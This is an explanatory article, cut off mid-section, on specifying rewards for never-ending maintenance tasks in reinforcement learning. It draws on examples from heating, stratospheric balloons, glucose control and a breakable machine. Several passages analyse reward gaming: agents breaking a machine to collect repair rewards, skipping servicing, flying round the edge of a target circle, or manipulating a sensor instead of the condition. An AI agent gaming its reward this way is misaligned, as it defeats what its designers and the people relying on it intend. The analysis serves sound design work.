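# Specifying rewards for maintenance tasks in agents that run without end

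## What a maintenance task is and how reward works when nothing ends

A maintenance task requires an agent to keep a condition true, with no point at which the task is finished. Examples include keeping a server room cool, holding a patient's blood glucose within a safe range, and keeping a balloon above its station. An achievement task, by contrast, ends once the agent reaches a goal, such as opening a door or putting a parcel on a shelf. Engineers have long built devices for maintenance tasks, such as the household thermostat, and mostly wrote the control rules by hand. In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error, the designer instead specifies a reward, a number that the program receives as it acts, and the program learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward. The difficulty is specifying a reward that the program can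 maximise only by keeping the condition true.

### States, rewards and returns

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), splits a learning problem into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. A robot's motors and sensors therefore count as part of the environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state, meaning the current situation, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and enters a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

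The theory assumes that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. If a heater needs ten minutes to warm up, the state must include how long the heater has been on as well as the room's temperature. A problem that meets this condition is a Markov decision process.

What the agent maximises is the return, which in the simplest case is the total of the rewards still to come:

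G = R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + … + R_T

where T is the last step. The individual numbers mean little by themselves. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, ask what a reward of 7 could mean, and their answer is that rewards get their meaning from the way they rank policies. In the simplest version the designer sorts all policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses that sorting if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return from the starting state than every unacceptable one. This makes a useful test for any proposed reward, though no reward passes it for every sorting. Abel and Ho restate a theorem from 2021: in any finite environment there is some sorting that no reward function can express if it depends only on the most recent step.

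The sum above has a last term, which suits episodic tasks. These break up into separate runs, such as games of chess or trips through a maze. After each run, the environment resets to a starting state, and the next run doesn't depend on how the last one went. Only the reward within a run counts. In a continuing task, the interaction never ends and all later reward counts.

When a task never ends, the sum of rewards can be infinite, so it may not show which of two policies is better. For example, suppose two controllers earn 1 point for every hour in which a room is at the right temperature. If one succeeds every hour and the other every second hour, both totals are infinite, even though the first controller does better. The usual remedies are to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay, or to compare policies by their average reward per step.

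Termination also needs a definition in terms of reward. Sutton and Barto treat the end of a run as a move into a state that leads only to itself and always yields zero reward. Ending is therefore worth zero, which is good or bad depending on what the agent would have collected by continuing. If a robot receives −1 for every step it spends in a maze, the best policy leaves as fast as possible. Adding 2 to every reward within the run makes each step earn 1, so the best policy never leaves. In a continuing task, adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the best policy, because it raises the discounted value of every state by the same amount, c/(1 − γ).

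Resets and terminations happen together in episodic tasks, but they are separate. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, study environments that never reset, environments that reset under predefined conditions, and environments in which the agent can request a reset, as a cleaning robot might ask to be returned to its dock when trapped by cables. A task with resets is still a continuing task if the rewards after the reset count. There can be good reason to count them. A walking robot that is penalized for falling and then carries on can learn a faster gait with occasional falls, whereas an episodic robot might learn to avoid falling above all else. Similarly, Sutton and Barto describe a can-collecting robot that earns 1 point for each can and loses 3 points if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue and recharge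 it.

A reset can also replenish resources, undo the agent's changes to the world or rescue the agent from a bad state, as Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*. In a maintenance task, these are often the agent's job. For example, an agent trained in a server room that is reset to 20 degrees every hour has never had to deal with a mistake more than an hour old.

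### Opening a door and keeping a room warm

Research on agents that store their goals explicitly distinguishes precisely between achievement and maintenance goals. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, use a Mars rover as their example. Performing an experiment on a rock is an achievement goal, which the rover drops once it has done the experiment. Having enough battery charge to get back to base is a maintenance goal, which the rover keeps wherever it goes. Keeping a room within an acceptable interval of temperatures is likewise a maintenance goal for a thermostat, and *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) explains that such a goal remains in place after it is first achieved.

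Harland and colleagues write a maintenance goal as maintain(k, m, S, F), which one can read as "once k is true, keep m true until S or F". F is a failure condition. S is called the success condition, which is a little misleading because it means only that the goal no longer matters, as when a rover is back at base. The definition allows m to fail. While m holds, the agent monitors it. When m fails, the agent adopts an achievement goal to restore it, and if the agent can foresee a failure, it may adopt another to prevent it. For example, the rover recharges after its battery has dropped too low, or cuts back its activity beforehand. A maintenance task therefore contains many small achievement tasks, each with a visible moment of success, and designers may be tempted to attach the reward to those moments.

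A maintenance task is defined by its aim and a continuing task by how the designer sets up the learning problem, so a task can be one without being the other. Balancing a pole on a moving cart is a maintenance task, and Sutton and Barto set it up both as an episodic task and as a continuing one. In the episodic version, the agent earns 1 point for each step until the pole falls, so the return is the number of steps the pole stayed up. In the continuing version, the agent loses 1 point at each fall, earns nothing otherwise, and discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step. A first fall after K steps contributes −γ^(K−1) to the return. With γ = 0.9, a first fall after 10 steps lowers the return by 0.39, and one after 50 steps lowers it by 0.006. Both versions reward keeping the pole up for as long as possible, but only the continuing one also penalises falls after the first.

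Such tasks are common in industry. Wan and colleagues mention inventory management, where the designer does not control the environment and so cannot reset it. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) add autonomous monitoring and industrial process control in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. They note that much of reinforcement learning's success has still come in episodic tasks. Climate control and drug dosing, such as by an insulin pump, have the same structure.

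### A single payment on completion

Habits from episodic tasks influence how people design rewards. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) have an AI model write reward code for simulated robots, and they prompt it to provide a "large, one-time terminal reward" on success. This is sensible for a robot that has to plug in a charger or push a package to a target, because nothing that matters to the task happens afterwards.

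Suppose a heating controller has the same kind of reward. It earns 100 points when the room first reaches 20 degrees and nothing after that. The controller starts at midnight, and the room reaches 20 degrees in half an hour. Controller A then holds the temperature until the following midnight, while controller B switches the heating off and lets the room go cold. Both earn 100 points at the same minute, so their returns are equal, discounted or not, and the reward gives the learning algorithm no signal favouring A. If the reward also deducts even a hundredth of a point for each minute of fuel use, B gets the higher return. More training will not help, because B's behaviour is then better under the reward as written. If the designer had instead given 1 point for every minute at 20 degrees, A would have earned 1,410 points over the day, and B perhaps 20 while the room cooled.

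Giving the 100 points at every arrival, instead of only at the first, is worse because the room must go cold before the controller can get more points. Abel and Ho describe the same problem in a runner whose only goal is to improve on the previous day's time. Unless backsliding counts against the runner, the optimal behaviour is to improve, slip back and improve again.

These examples involve two kinds of reward. The agent receives a state-based reward at every step in which the condition holds, and a transition-based reward for a change, such as a repair, when it happens.

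The code does not always make clear whether a designer has written a terminal reward or a state-based one. In the charger task of Lee and colleagues, the model's first attempt adds 8 points at any step in which the charger is within 5 millimetres and 0.2 radians of its goal position. A comment in the code calls this a terminal reward, which is correct if the run ends at the first such step. If the run continues, the same line acts as a state-based reward, because it rewards the robot at each step for keeping the charger plugged in.

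### A machine that breaks down

In a simple maintenance task, a machine is either working or broken, and its owner wants it working. The agent can wait, repair the machine, or break it. A working machine fails with probability 0.05 per step. A repair takes one step and always succeeds.

| State now | Action | State one step later |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Wait | Working (probability 0.95) or broken (0.05) |
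| Working | Repair | Same as waiting |
| Working | Break | Broken |
| Broken | Wait | Broken |
| Broken | Repair | Working |
| Broken | Break | Broken |

If the agent only waits, a working machine runs for 20 steps on average before it fails, and it has about a 0.6% chance of lasting 100 steps. A failed machine stays broken until the agent repairs it.

Real agents can often do something like breaking the machine. A cooling controller can let the room overheat, and a program that restarts crashed services usually has permission to stop healthy ones.

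A deterministic policy for this problem assigns one action to each of the two states, so there are nine policies. The owner would accept two of them. Both repair the machine when it breaks, but one waits while the machine works and the other orders pointless repairs. Each of the remaining seven either breaks a working machine or fails to repair a broken one. Sorting the policies into acceptable and unacceptable is therefore easy, but the table still lacks a column of rewards. One designer might reward every step in which the machine works, another might reward every repair, and a third might penalize every breakdown. These rewards do not all rank the nine policies in the same order, though they all sound like ways of asking for a working machine.

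### What the designer has to decide

The reward column is only part of a specification. For a maintenance task that runs without end, the designer has at least these choices to make:

1. What counts as the condition being true. This may be a single set-point, such as 20 degrees, or a target band around it, and a near miss may or may not earn something.
2. Whether to pay for the condition or for changes such as repairs.
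3. How to stop the agent from undoing its own work. Some designers subtract an impact penalty, a charge for changing the world relative to a reference state, or baseline. Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a forum post by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, deals with how the choice of baseline affects such a penalty.
4. Whether to compare policies by discounted or by average reward.
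5. What a failure costs, what a reset costs, and what follows in the agent's accounts when somebody shuts it down.
6. How to train the agent if nobody can reset the environment.
7. How to make sure that the agent maintains the condition itself and not merely the reading of it. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, on the ground that the agent must not be able to change its own task at will. In a real building the reward may come from a thermometer on the wall, and the agent may control the vent next to it.

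## Defining the condition and shaping the reward around it

To turn "keep it there" into a reward, a designer needs a success measure and a training reward. The success measure is how people judge the finished controller, and for a maintenance task it is usually the share of time the system spends in the target band. The training reward is what the agent receives at each step while it learns. The simplest plan is to use the same measure for both, giving 1 for each step inside the band and 0 for each step outside. Designers of balloon and insulin controllers mostly choose a different training reward, because with the simple one an agent outside the band receives 0 whether it moves toward the band or away from it.

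### Keeping a balloon over its station

A stratospheric balloon floats about twice as high as a passenger plane flies, and it can steer only by changing its altitude and drifting with the wind it finds there. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) introduced a Google simulator for controlling these balloons. It measures success as the fraction of time that the balloon is within 50 km of a fixed ground station. All distances within that range count equally, as do all distances beyond it, so a balloon 49 km away counts as much as one directly overhead.

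If the training reward worked the same way, an agent 300 km from its station would earn nothing whether it drifted closer or further off. It could learn only from flights that happened to enter the circle. Loon, a sister company of Google that used balloons to provide internet access, dealt with this by paying a smaller reward outside the circle:

R = 1 if d < 50

R = 0.4 × 2^(−(d − 50)/τ) otherwise

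Here d is the distance from the station in kilometres, and τ is a half-life, the extra distance over which the reward halves. If τ is 100 km, the reward is 0.4 just outside the circle, 0.2 at 150 km and 0.1 at 250 km.

The cliff constant, 0.4, makes the reward drop abruptly at the boundary, which gives the agent a reason to bring the balloon into range. With a constant of 1, a balloon at 51 km would earn 0.99 per step, almost as much as one in range.

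Loon trained its controller on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. AI Business reported that the trained controller kept balloons in range 55.1% of the time, compared with 40.5% for StationSeeker, the controller that Loon's engineers had tuned by hand over several years. The difference is about 3.5 hours a day.

Rewarding approach can make the training reward and the success measure rank two controllers differently. Suppose one balloon hovers 60 km away for a whole flight, while another spends 30% of its time inside the circle and the rest 350 km away. With τ at 100 km, the hovering balloon averages a reward of 0.37 per step, more than the other's 0.34, even though it was never in range.

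Some evidence suggests that this isn't a serious problem for the Loon reward. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested Loon's learned controller against a planner on 10,000 simulated two-day flights. The planner simulates the next 12 hours, improves its plan step by step, carries out the first 72 minutes and then plans again. The planner kept the balloon in range 39.4% of the time, and the learned controller 31.8%. The planner also earned more of the Loon reward, about 513 points per flight against 426, although it was not trying to maximise that reward. Pasetsky and colleagues conclude that the Loon reward is a reasonable proxy for time in range and does not explain the learned controller's lower score. However, each flight had 960 steps, so both controllers must have earned roughly a quarter of their reward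 outside the circle.

(The learned controller's 31.8% is far below the 55.1% from Loon's own test. Scores like these depend heavily on the winds, so they are only comparable between controllers that flew in the same ones.)

The planner also replaces time in range with a different objective, the squared distance from the station plus a penalty for a low battery. It therefore plans with a set-point, even though people judge the controller by a band. The planner uses this objective because it improves a plan by making small changes and following the slope of the objective, and time in range has almost no slope. Moving a planned path from 80 km out to 70 km out leaves time in range unchanged but lowers the squared distance from 6,400 to 4,900. The battery penalty can reach 2,500, which equals the squared distance at the edge of the circle.

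The set-point controller's better score can't be attributed to set-points alone, because the controller also differs from the learned one in other ways. For example, it needs about 120 times as much computing per step. It also relies on its wind estimates, and it lost its lead once the simulated forecast errors reached about three times their normal size.

### Flying round the edge

The Loon reward is flat inside the circle, like the success measure. *Resource-Constrained Station-Keeping for Helium Balloons using Reinforcement Learning* (Saunders, Prenevost and colleagues, 2023) applied this reward to latex balloons, which rise by dropping sand and sink by venting helium, and cannot replace either. The trained controller stayed within 50 km for 25% of three-day flights.

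A year later, some of the same researchers found that balloons trained this way often flew round the perimeter of the circle. *Identifying Optimal Launch Sites of High-Altitude Latex-Balloons using Bayesian Optimisation* (Saunders, Saeedi and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the agent exploiting the region's geometry. A balloon that follows the perimeter halfway round travels 157 km, compared with 100 km straight across the middle, so at the same wind speed it collects reward for about 57% longer. However, a small error in the wind forecast can push it out of the circle.

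Their remedy was to replace the flat reward inside the circle with a curve:

R = (1 − tanh(d/20 − 3))/2 if d < 50

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so this reward falls smoothly as the balloon moves outwards. It is about 1.00 at the centre, 0.97 at 25 km, 0.88 at 40 km and 0.73 at the edge. The reward outside the circle is unchanged.

The curve is nearly flat over the inner half of the radius, so it does little to pull the balloon to the exact centre. It does reduce the reward lost by keeping a safety margin. Under the flat reward, flying a half-circle at 40 km from the station instead of 50 km yields 20% less reward because the path is shorter. Under the curved reward, the loss is only about 4% because each kilometre yields more.

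Saunders and colleagues trained one controller with each reward on winds from November 2022 to January 2023, and both learned to spend about 45 steps per flight in range. They then tested the controllers on winds from February 2023, which neither had encountered:

| Reward inside the circle | Average steps in range, unseen winds | Share of flights that reached the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 14.11 | 0.29 |
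| Curved | 23.20 | 0.49 |

The two controllers differed on the success measure only when the winds changed from those used in training. The curved reward also got more flights into the circle, which is a little surprising because it leaves the reward outside the circle unchanged. The likely reason is that an agent that aims for the perimeter misses the circle altogether when the wind is slightly off, whereas one that aims further in still passes through its edge.

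The curved reward kept its advantage when the researchers searched for the best launch place and time on each February day. With one search method, the best flights averaged 87 steps in range under the curved reward and 68 under the flat one. The comparison covers two trained controllers at one site over one month, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

Flying near the edge can also be the right choice. Greaves and Castro show a flight in which StationSeeker heads straight for the centre and the wind pushes it out of the circle. In the same situation, Loon's learned controller stays near the edge and remains in range longer. A reward that fell steeply from the centre might have discouraged this, but the gentle curve doesn't necessarily, because ten hours at 45 km still earn more than six hours overhead.

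### Band or set-point for blood glucose

The choice between a band and a set-point has a longer history in diabetes. An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a control program that connects them, typically making a decision every five minutes. The usual target band is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). In *GUIDE*, Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues (2026) describe the primary aim as maximising time in this band while minimising time above and below it. Their best method kept glucose in the band 85.5% of the time in simulation.

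Time in range alone would be a poor success measure here, because low glucose is the more immediate danger. A controller that keeps glucose in the band 75% of the time and above it the other 25% is mediocre, but one that lets glucose fall below the band for that 25% could kill the patient. Clinicians therefore use several limits together. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (Beolet, Adenis and colleagues, 2023) lists targets of more than 70% of time in the band, less than 4% below 70 mg/dL, less than 1% below 54 mg/dL and less than 25% above 180 mg/dL.

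Beolet and colleagues considered a simple reward of 1 inside the band and 0 outside, so maximising the reward means maximising time in range. They found that this reward gave too little information at high glucose levels, and the resulting controller sometimes could not bring glucose down after a meal. This is the same problem as with the balloon 300 km away. A fall from 300 to 250 mg/dL is progress, but the reward is zero at both levels.

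The simple reward was useful for evaluation instead. With a discount factor γ, a controller that keeps glucose in range for a fraction p of the time has an average discounted return of p/(1 − γ) under this reward. The researchers used γ = 0.99, so an average return of 74 corresponds to 74% of time in range. They could train a controller on the shaped reward and then use recorded patient data to estimate its return under the simple one. This seems like a good arrangement for maintenance tasks in general, since the designer can shape the training reward freely and still measure the outcome people care about.

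How much does the shape matter? Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried four reward tables on a simulated adult. All four paid 1 between 90 and 140 mg/dL, and 0.1 in the rest of the target band. They differed only in the penalties outside it:

| Table | Penalty from 30 to 70 | Penalty from 180 to 300 | Penalty beyond | Time in range |
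|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −10 | 75% |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 88% |
| 3 | −0.5 at 70, sloping to −1 at 30 | −0.5 at 180, sloping to −1 at 300 | −1 | 86% |
| 4 | −0.6 at 70, sloping to −1 at 30 | −0.4 at 180, sloping to −1 at 300 | −1 | 93% |

The score changed by 18 points even though the definition of the condition stayed the same. The biggest single gain came from making the penalties smaller. Zhu and colleagues did this to keep learning stable, because a neural network has to predict future reward, and rare values of −10 among ordinary values between −1 and 1 make that harder.

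Like Loon's half-life, the slopes give the agent credit for moving in the right direction. They matter more when the agent discounts future rewards heavily. This agent used γ = 0.9 per five-minute step, so a reward two hours away counted for only 8% of its value, and when glucose was very high, the agent had little to gain from the band itself. The best table also gives a lower reward for a slightly low reading than for a slightly high one.

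Each table has only one score, so the two-point difference between tables 2 and 3 may well be noise. The 93% also overstates how well the system handles more variable conditions. When the researchers tested the finished system on ten virtual adults with more variable meals and physiology, it kept glucose in range 85.6% of the time, against 77.6% for a standard treatment.

None of these tables is a set-point reward, but *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares two such rewards with a zone reward. The zone reward is 1 from 100 to 140 mg/dL and lower on either side, with a separate penalty if glucose becomes so extreme that the run ends. The set-point rewards subtract a measure of glucose risk that is zero at only one glucose value. Lv, Wu and colleagues used the same learning algorithm, network and settings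 for all three rewards, and ran the tests on ten virtual adults.

| Reward | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | 83.5% | 0.3% |
| Set-point, Kovatchev risk | 82.7% | 0.8% |
| Set-point, Magni risk | 76.4% | 0.4% |

Lv and colleagues say the band makes the controller more robust to sensor errors and to differences between patients. This is plausible because, if the set-point is 112 and the sensor reads 125, a set-point reward encourages the controller to act on what may be a measurement error, whereas the zone reward does not.

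However, the zone reward beat the better set-point reward by only 0.8 points of time in range, while the two set-point rewards were 6.3 points apart. Their formulas may explain these differences. In its usual form, the Kovatchev risk is zero at about 112 mg/dL and equally high at 70 and 180, the two ends of the clinical band. The Magni risk is zero at about 139 and equally high at 70 and 280. A controller trained on the Magni risk aims closer to the upper limit and is penalized less for exceeding it, so one would expect it to avoid low glucose but allow more high glucose.

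Beolet and colleagues found something similar by adding up each candidate reward over days of patient data and checking how well the totals tracked the clinical measures. The Magni reward was one of the two that tracked time in range and time below range least well. So where the reward peaks, and how steeply it falls on each side, may well matter more than whether the top is flat. Checking a candidate reward against recorded data this way also takes little compute, because it requires no training.

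### When a flat band is enough

Even a flat reward, which is the same everywhere in the band, gives the agent a reason to keep some distance from the boundary if it expects to be pushed out and lose reward. The margin will be about right if the disturbances in training resemble those in use, the agent looks far enough ahead, and all points in the band really are equally good.

The latex balloons failed the first of these conditions because the agent had learned which risks were safe in one winter's winds, and some of those risks were not safe in February.

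Another common reason an agent stays near one edge of the band is a penalty that favours that side. If a heating controller is penalised for using fuel and its reward is flat from 19 to 21 degrees, it will spend the winter close to 19, where one open door takes the room out of the band. This may be what the owner wants, as it saves fuel. If the owner would rather have 20 degrees and pay for it, the flat band is the wrong definition of the condition, and better training will not fix that.

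A designer can add a margin in several ways. The zone reward is full only from 100 to 140 mg/dL, although the clinical band runs from 70 to 180. The curved balloon reward decreases towards the boundary. The tables of Zhu and colleagues amount to two rings, with full reward in the inner one and a tenth of that in the outer one. A balloon designer could likewise give full reward within 25 km and partial reward from 25 to 50 km.

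All of these put the margin in the training reward and leave the success measure unchanged, which seems right. If the designer narrowed the success measure too, a controller that operated well near the edge of the allowed range would be scored as a failure.

A set-point makes more sense when the harm grows steadily with distance from one value, or when the optimiser needs a reward that slopes everywhere, as the balloon planner does. But the agent may use fuel, insulin or battery charge on unnecessary corrections.

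### Stating the condition as a formula

The share of time in the band leaves out when the failures happen. A server room that is in its band 95% of the time might be too hot for one minute in every twenty, or for 18 days in a row each summer. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about whole sequences of events, can make such distinctions. If m stands for "the condition holds", three basic statements are:

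- Always m: the condition holds at every step.
- Eventually always m: from some step onwards, the condition holds without interruption.
- Again and again m: however long the run has lasted, the condition will hold at some later step.

The machine from the previous section, which fails with probability 0.05 per step, shows how hard it is to choose a condition. No policy can keep it working always, or even always from some point on, because on an endless run it is certain to keep failing. Any policy that repairs the machine when it breaks will make it work again and again, but so will a policy that deliberately breaks the machine whenever it works and then repairs it. Under that policy the machine works half the time, compared with about 95% of the time if the agent leaves it alone until it fails. Limiting the length of each outage would not help, because every deliberate breakdown lasts only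 one step.

An agent rewarded only for satisfying "always" would also have no reason to recover after the condition fails, because nothing it does later can make the statement true. The maintenance goals of Harland and colleagues avoid this by allowing the condition to fail and requiring the agent to restore it. If every restoration succeeds and the goal never lapses, this requirement amounts to "again and again".

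Kazemi and colleagues turn formulas of this kind into rewards for an agent that never resets. Their method accepts only statements that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, which includes "eventually always" and "again and again" but excludes "always". It translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that runs alongside the environment and tracks progress towards satisfying the formula. The reward depends on both the automaton and the environment, and the agent maximises its average reward per step.

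An average reward suits "eventually always". Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step in the band, follows a fixed policy and acts in an environment with finitely many states. If it keeps returning to some state outside the band, that state takes up a fixed share of all steps, and the average stays below 1. An average of exactly 1 therefore means the agent eventually stays in the band.

Counting steps in the band can misrank policies when the formula requires the agent to be there "again and again". Suppose one policy has an even chance of staying in the band forever or getting stuck outside it forever, so its expected average is 0.5. Another policy is in the band for one step in ten, without end, and averages 0.1. The first policy scores higher but satisfies the formula only with probability 0.5, while the second satisfies it with certainty.

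Kazemi and colleagues prove their guarantees for communicating environments, where the agent can get from any state to any other. In these environments, an agent outside the band can always find a way back, so it never has to risk getting stuck. The breaking machine meets this condition, but a balloon that can burst does not.

Their method also lets the designer rank two objectives. The agent first maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, then maximises an ordinary average reward among the policies that do so. For the machine, "again and again" would rule out every policy that leaves it broken, and a reward of 1 per working step would then favour the policy that keeps it working 95% of the time over the one that keeps it working half the time. The formula alone does not distinguish between those two policies, so the designer still needs a reward for each step.

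## Paying for the condition or paying for the repair

The machine that fails with probability 0.05 per step is simple enough to compare rewards exactly. Consider three ways of running it. The honest policy only repairs failures, so the machine works for 20 steps out of every 21 on average. The breaker alternates between breaking the machine and repairing it. The neglectful policy never repairs anything, and the machine ends up permanently broken. Their average reward per step depends on what the designer pays for:

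| Policy | +1 per working step | +1 per repair | −1 per breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20/21 (0.952) | 1/21 (0.048) | −1/21 (−0.048) |
| Breaker | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neglectful | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(A repair counts here only if it turns a broken machine into a working one. Each of the nine possible policies then falls into one of these rows.)

Only the reward for the machine's condition ranks the honest policy highest. Rewarding repairs makes breaking the machine worth more than ten times as much as looking after it. Discounting doesn't help, because a policy that breaks the machine to repair it completes its first repair within two steps and another every two steps after that.

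Penalizing breakdowns fails for a different reason. A machine that is already broken cannot break down again, so the agent does best by leaving it broken. The same penalty works in Sutton and Barto's continuing version of pole balancing because the environment resets the pole automatically after each failure.

Paying for repairs gives the agent a stronger incentive to break the machine when the machine is more reliable. If the machine fails with probability p per step, the honest policy earns p/(1 + p) per step, while a policy of breaking the machine and then repairing it earns 0.5 per step regardless of p. For a machine that fails about once in 1,000 steps, the honest policy earns about 0.001 per step.

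Removing the break action would fix this example, but an agent can also cause failures by neglecting maintenance. Suppose free servicing would cut the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.01. If the agent receives a reward of 1 per repair, servicing would lower its average reward from 0.048 to 0.010 per step, so it does better to skip servicing. If it receives 1 per working step instead, servicing would raise its average reward from 0.952 to 0.990.

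In general, a one-sided reward, which rewards a change but carries no penalty when the change reverses, gives the agent a reason to make the change happen again. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculate the size of this incentive. If an agent receives a reward equal to each increase in some measure of progress and loses nothing for decreases, it earns half of the measure's total up-and-down movement each time it completes a loop back to its starting state. They gave such a bonus to agents in two simple navigation tasks, and none of the 20 agents learned to reach the goal.

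### Charging for damage as well

The obvious repair to this scheme is to charge for damage what the agent earns for undoing it. To write this down for any maintenance task, let D(t) be the drive at step t, a number that measures how far the maintained variables are from where they should be. For the machine, D is 0 when it works and 1 when it is broken. For a heated room, D might be the number of degrees away from 20. The two-sided reward is the fall in drive over one step:

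R = D(t) − D(t+1)

A repair earns 1 and a breakdown costs 1. The discounted return is then

G = [D(0) − D(1)] + γ[D(1) − D(2)] + γ²[D(2) − D(3)] + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D(1) appears once with a factor of −1 and once with γ, D(2) appears with −γ and γ², and so on. Each pair nearly cancels, which leaves

G = D(0) − (1 − γ)[D(1) + γD(2) + γ²D(3) + …]

This is called a telescoping sum. It requires only that D stay within some fixed limit, so that the leftover term at the end shrinks to zero.

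The last bracket is what the agent would lose in total if the designer simply charged it D at every step. The agent cannot change D(0), so maximising G means minimising the bracket. Under discounting, the two-sided reward therefore ranks all policies exactly as a state-based cost on D does. With γ = 0.99 and a machine that starts out working, the returns are:

| Policy | Fall in drive | Charge of D at every step |
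|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.048 | −4.8 |
| Breaker | −0.503 | −50.3 |
| Wait and never repair | −0.840 | −84.0 |

The order is the same, but the differences are 100 times smaller, because 1 − γ is 0.01. This matters when the reward also includes other terms, such as the cost of spare parts for each repair. With a reward of 1 per repair, the agent stops repairing once the parts cost more than about 0.17, although the designer might expect it to make every repair that costs less than 1. The limit is lower because the machine will soon fail again, and the penalty for that failure will cancel most of the reward. With a penalty of 1 per broken step, the agent keeps repairing until the parts cost about 17.

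The reward for a repair must also closely match the penalty for a breakdown. If the penalty is 1 and γ is 0.99, repairing the machine without deliberately breaking it is the best policy only when the repair reward is between about 0.83 and 1.01. Below that range the agent leaves the machine broken, and above it the agent goes back to breaking the machine on purpose. With γ = 0.999, the range is only 0.98 to 1.001. At γ = 0.99, if the log records every repair but the fault detector misses 2% of breakdowns, that is enough to make breaking the machine worthwhile again. A reward for each working step doesn't require this balance, although it still depends on an accurate reading of the state.

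Under average reward, there is no useful range. Over n steps, the payments add up to D(0) − D(n). If D is bounded, this total divided by n tends to zero as the run gets longer, whatever the agent does. The honest policy, the breaker and the neglectful policy all score zero, so the reward gives no guidance. In the machine example, the number of repairs never differs from the number of breakdowns by more than one, so the payments for repairs and the charges for breakdowns nearly cancel.

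### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

The main theory built on this kind of reward is a neuroscientific account of where an animal's rewards come from. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposes that food, water or warmth is rewarding to the extent that it moves the body's internal state closer to a set-point. The paper defines drive as a distance from that set-point and reward as the fall in drive.

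The paper's central proof is the telescoping argument. For any path that ends at the set-point, the discounted sum of rewards equals the starting drive minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of later drives. The path with the highest reward is therefore the one with the least discounted deviation. In an endless task with regular disturbances, the path need not end at the set-point, but the version above covers that case if the drive is bounded.

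The result depends on discounting. Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with an hour's walk on a hill from a drop-off point to a pick-up point, where height represents drive. The walker earns points by going down and loses them by going up. Without discounting, every route has the same total, including one that spends most of the hour at the summit. With discounting, the best route goes down immediately and stays at the bottom for as long as possible. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) repeat the requirement for discounting in their review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*.

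The equivalence holds for any sensible drive, so the designer still has to choose one. Keramati and Gutkin define the drive by raising each variable's deviation to a power n, adding the results and taking the m-th root, with n greater than m and both above 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, an agent that is short only of food gets a reward of 19 for eating one unit if it is 10 units short, and 3 if it is 2 units short. The reward also depends on other needs. An agent that is 2 units short of water gets 3 for drinking one unit if it is well fed, but only 0.8 if it is also 3 units short of food. In a building, a drive like this would make the agent deal with a large temperature error before a small humidity error.

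An agent that earns rewards for reducing drive can still learn to act in advance. In a 1980 experiment, rats received ethanol after a cue, and the ethanol lowered their body temperature. The drop faded over eight days. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, which suggests they had learned to warm up beforehand. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same. Warming up early moves the agent away from the set-point and loses it a little reward, but prevents a larger deviation later.

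They also show the effect of adding a one-sided bonus to this reward. Suppose the drive is the squared deviation and each meal of size K earns an extra T for tasting good. Each meal then earns the same reward as it would without the bonus if the set-point were higher by T/(2K), and the simulated agents overate. A designer could easily make the same mistake with a heater. If each burst of heat raises the temperature by half a degree and earns a bonus of 1 point, heating earns the same reward as it would without the bonus if the target were 21 degrees instead of 20.

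Because the drive D is never negative, the return cannot exceed D's starting value. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) proves this cap for a reward with three needs, but agents with an action that reset their needs mostly failed to learn the task.

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, gives a state-based version of the theory, in which the reward at every step is the logarithm of the agent's probability of surviving that step. The chances of surviving successive steps multiply, so their logarithms add, and maximising the total reward raises a lower bound on the log of the chance of surviving the whole run. In the test environment, the battery part of this reward is −(E − 60)²/1000, where E is the charge in per cent, so it is zero at 60% and −1.6 at 20%. This penalty is a squared distance from a set-point, much like Keramati and Gutkin's drive, but the agent incurs it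 at every step. Rewarding the fall in drive would have been useless for Yoshida's objective, which is the average reward per step.

### Adding payments for progress without changing the task

A designer may want to reward both the condition and progress toward it. Potential-based shaping adds the reward for progress without changing which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the main theorem in 1999, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out its conditions.

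The designer keeps the original reward and chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, usually higher for more promising states. A move from state s to state s′ earns an additional

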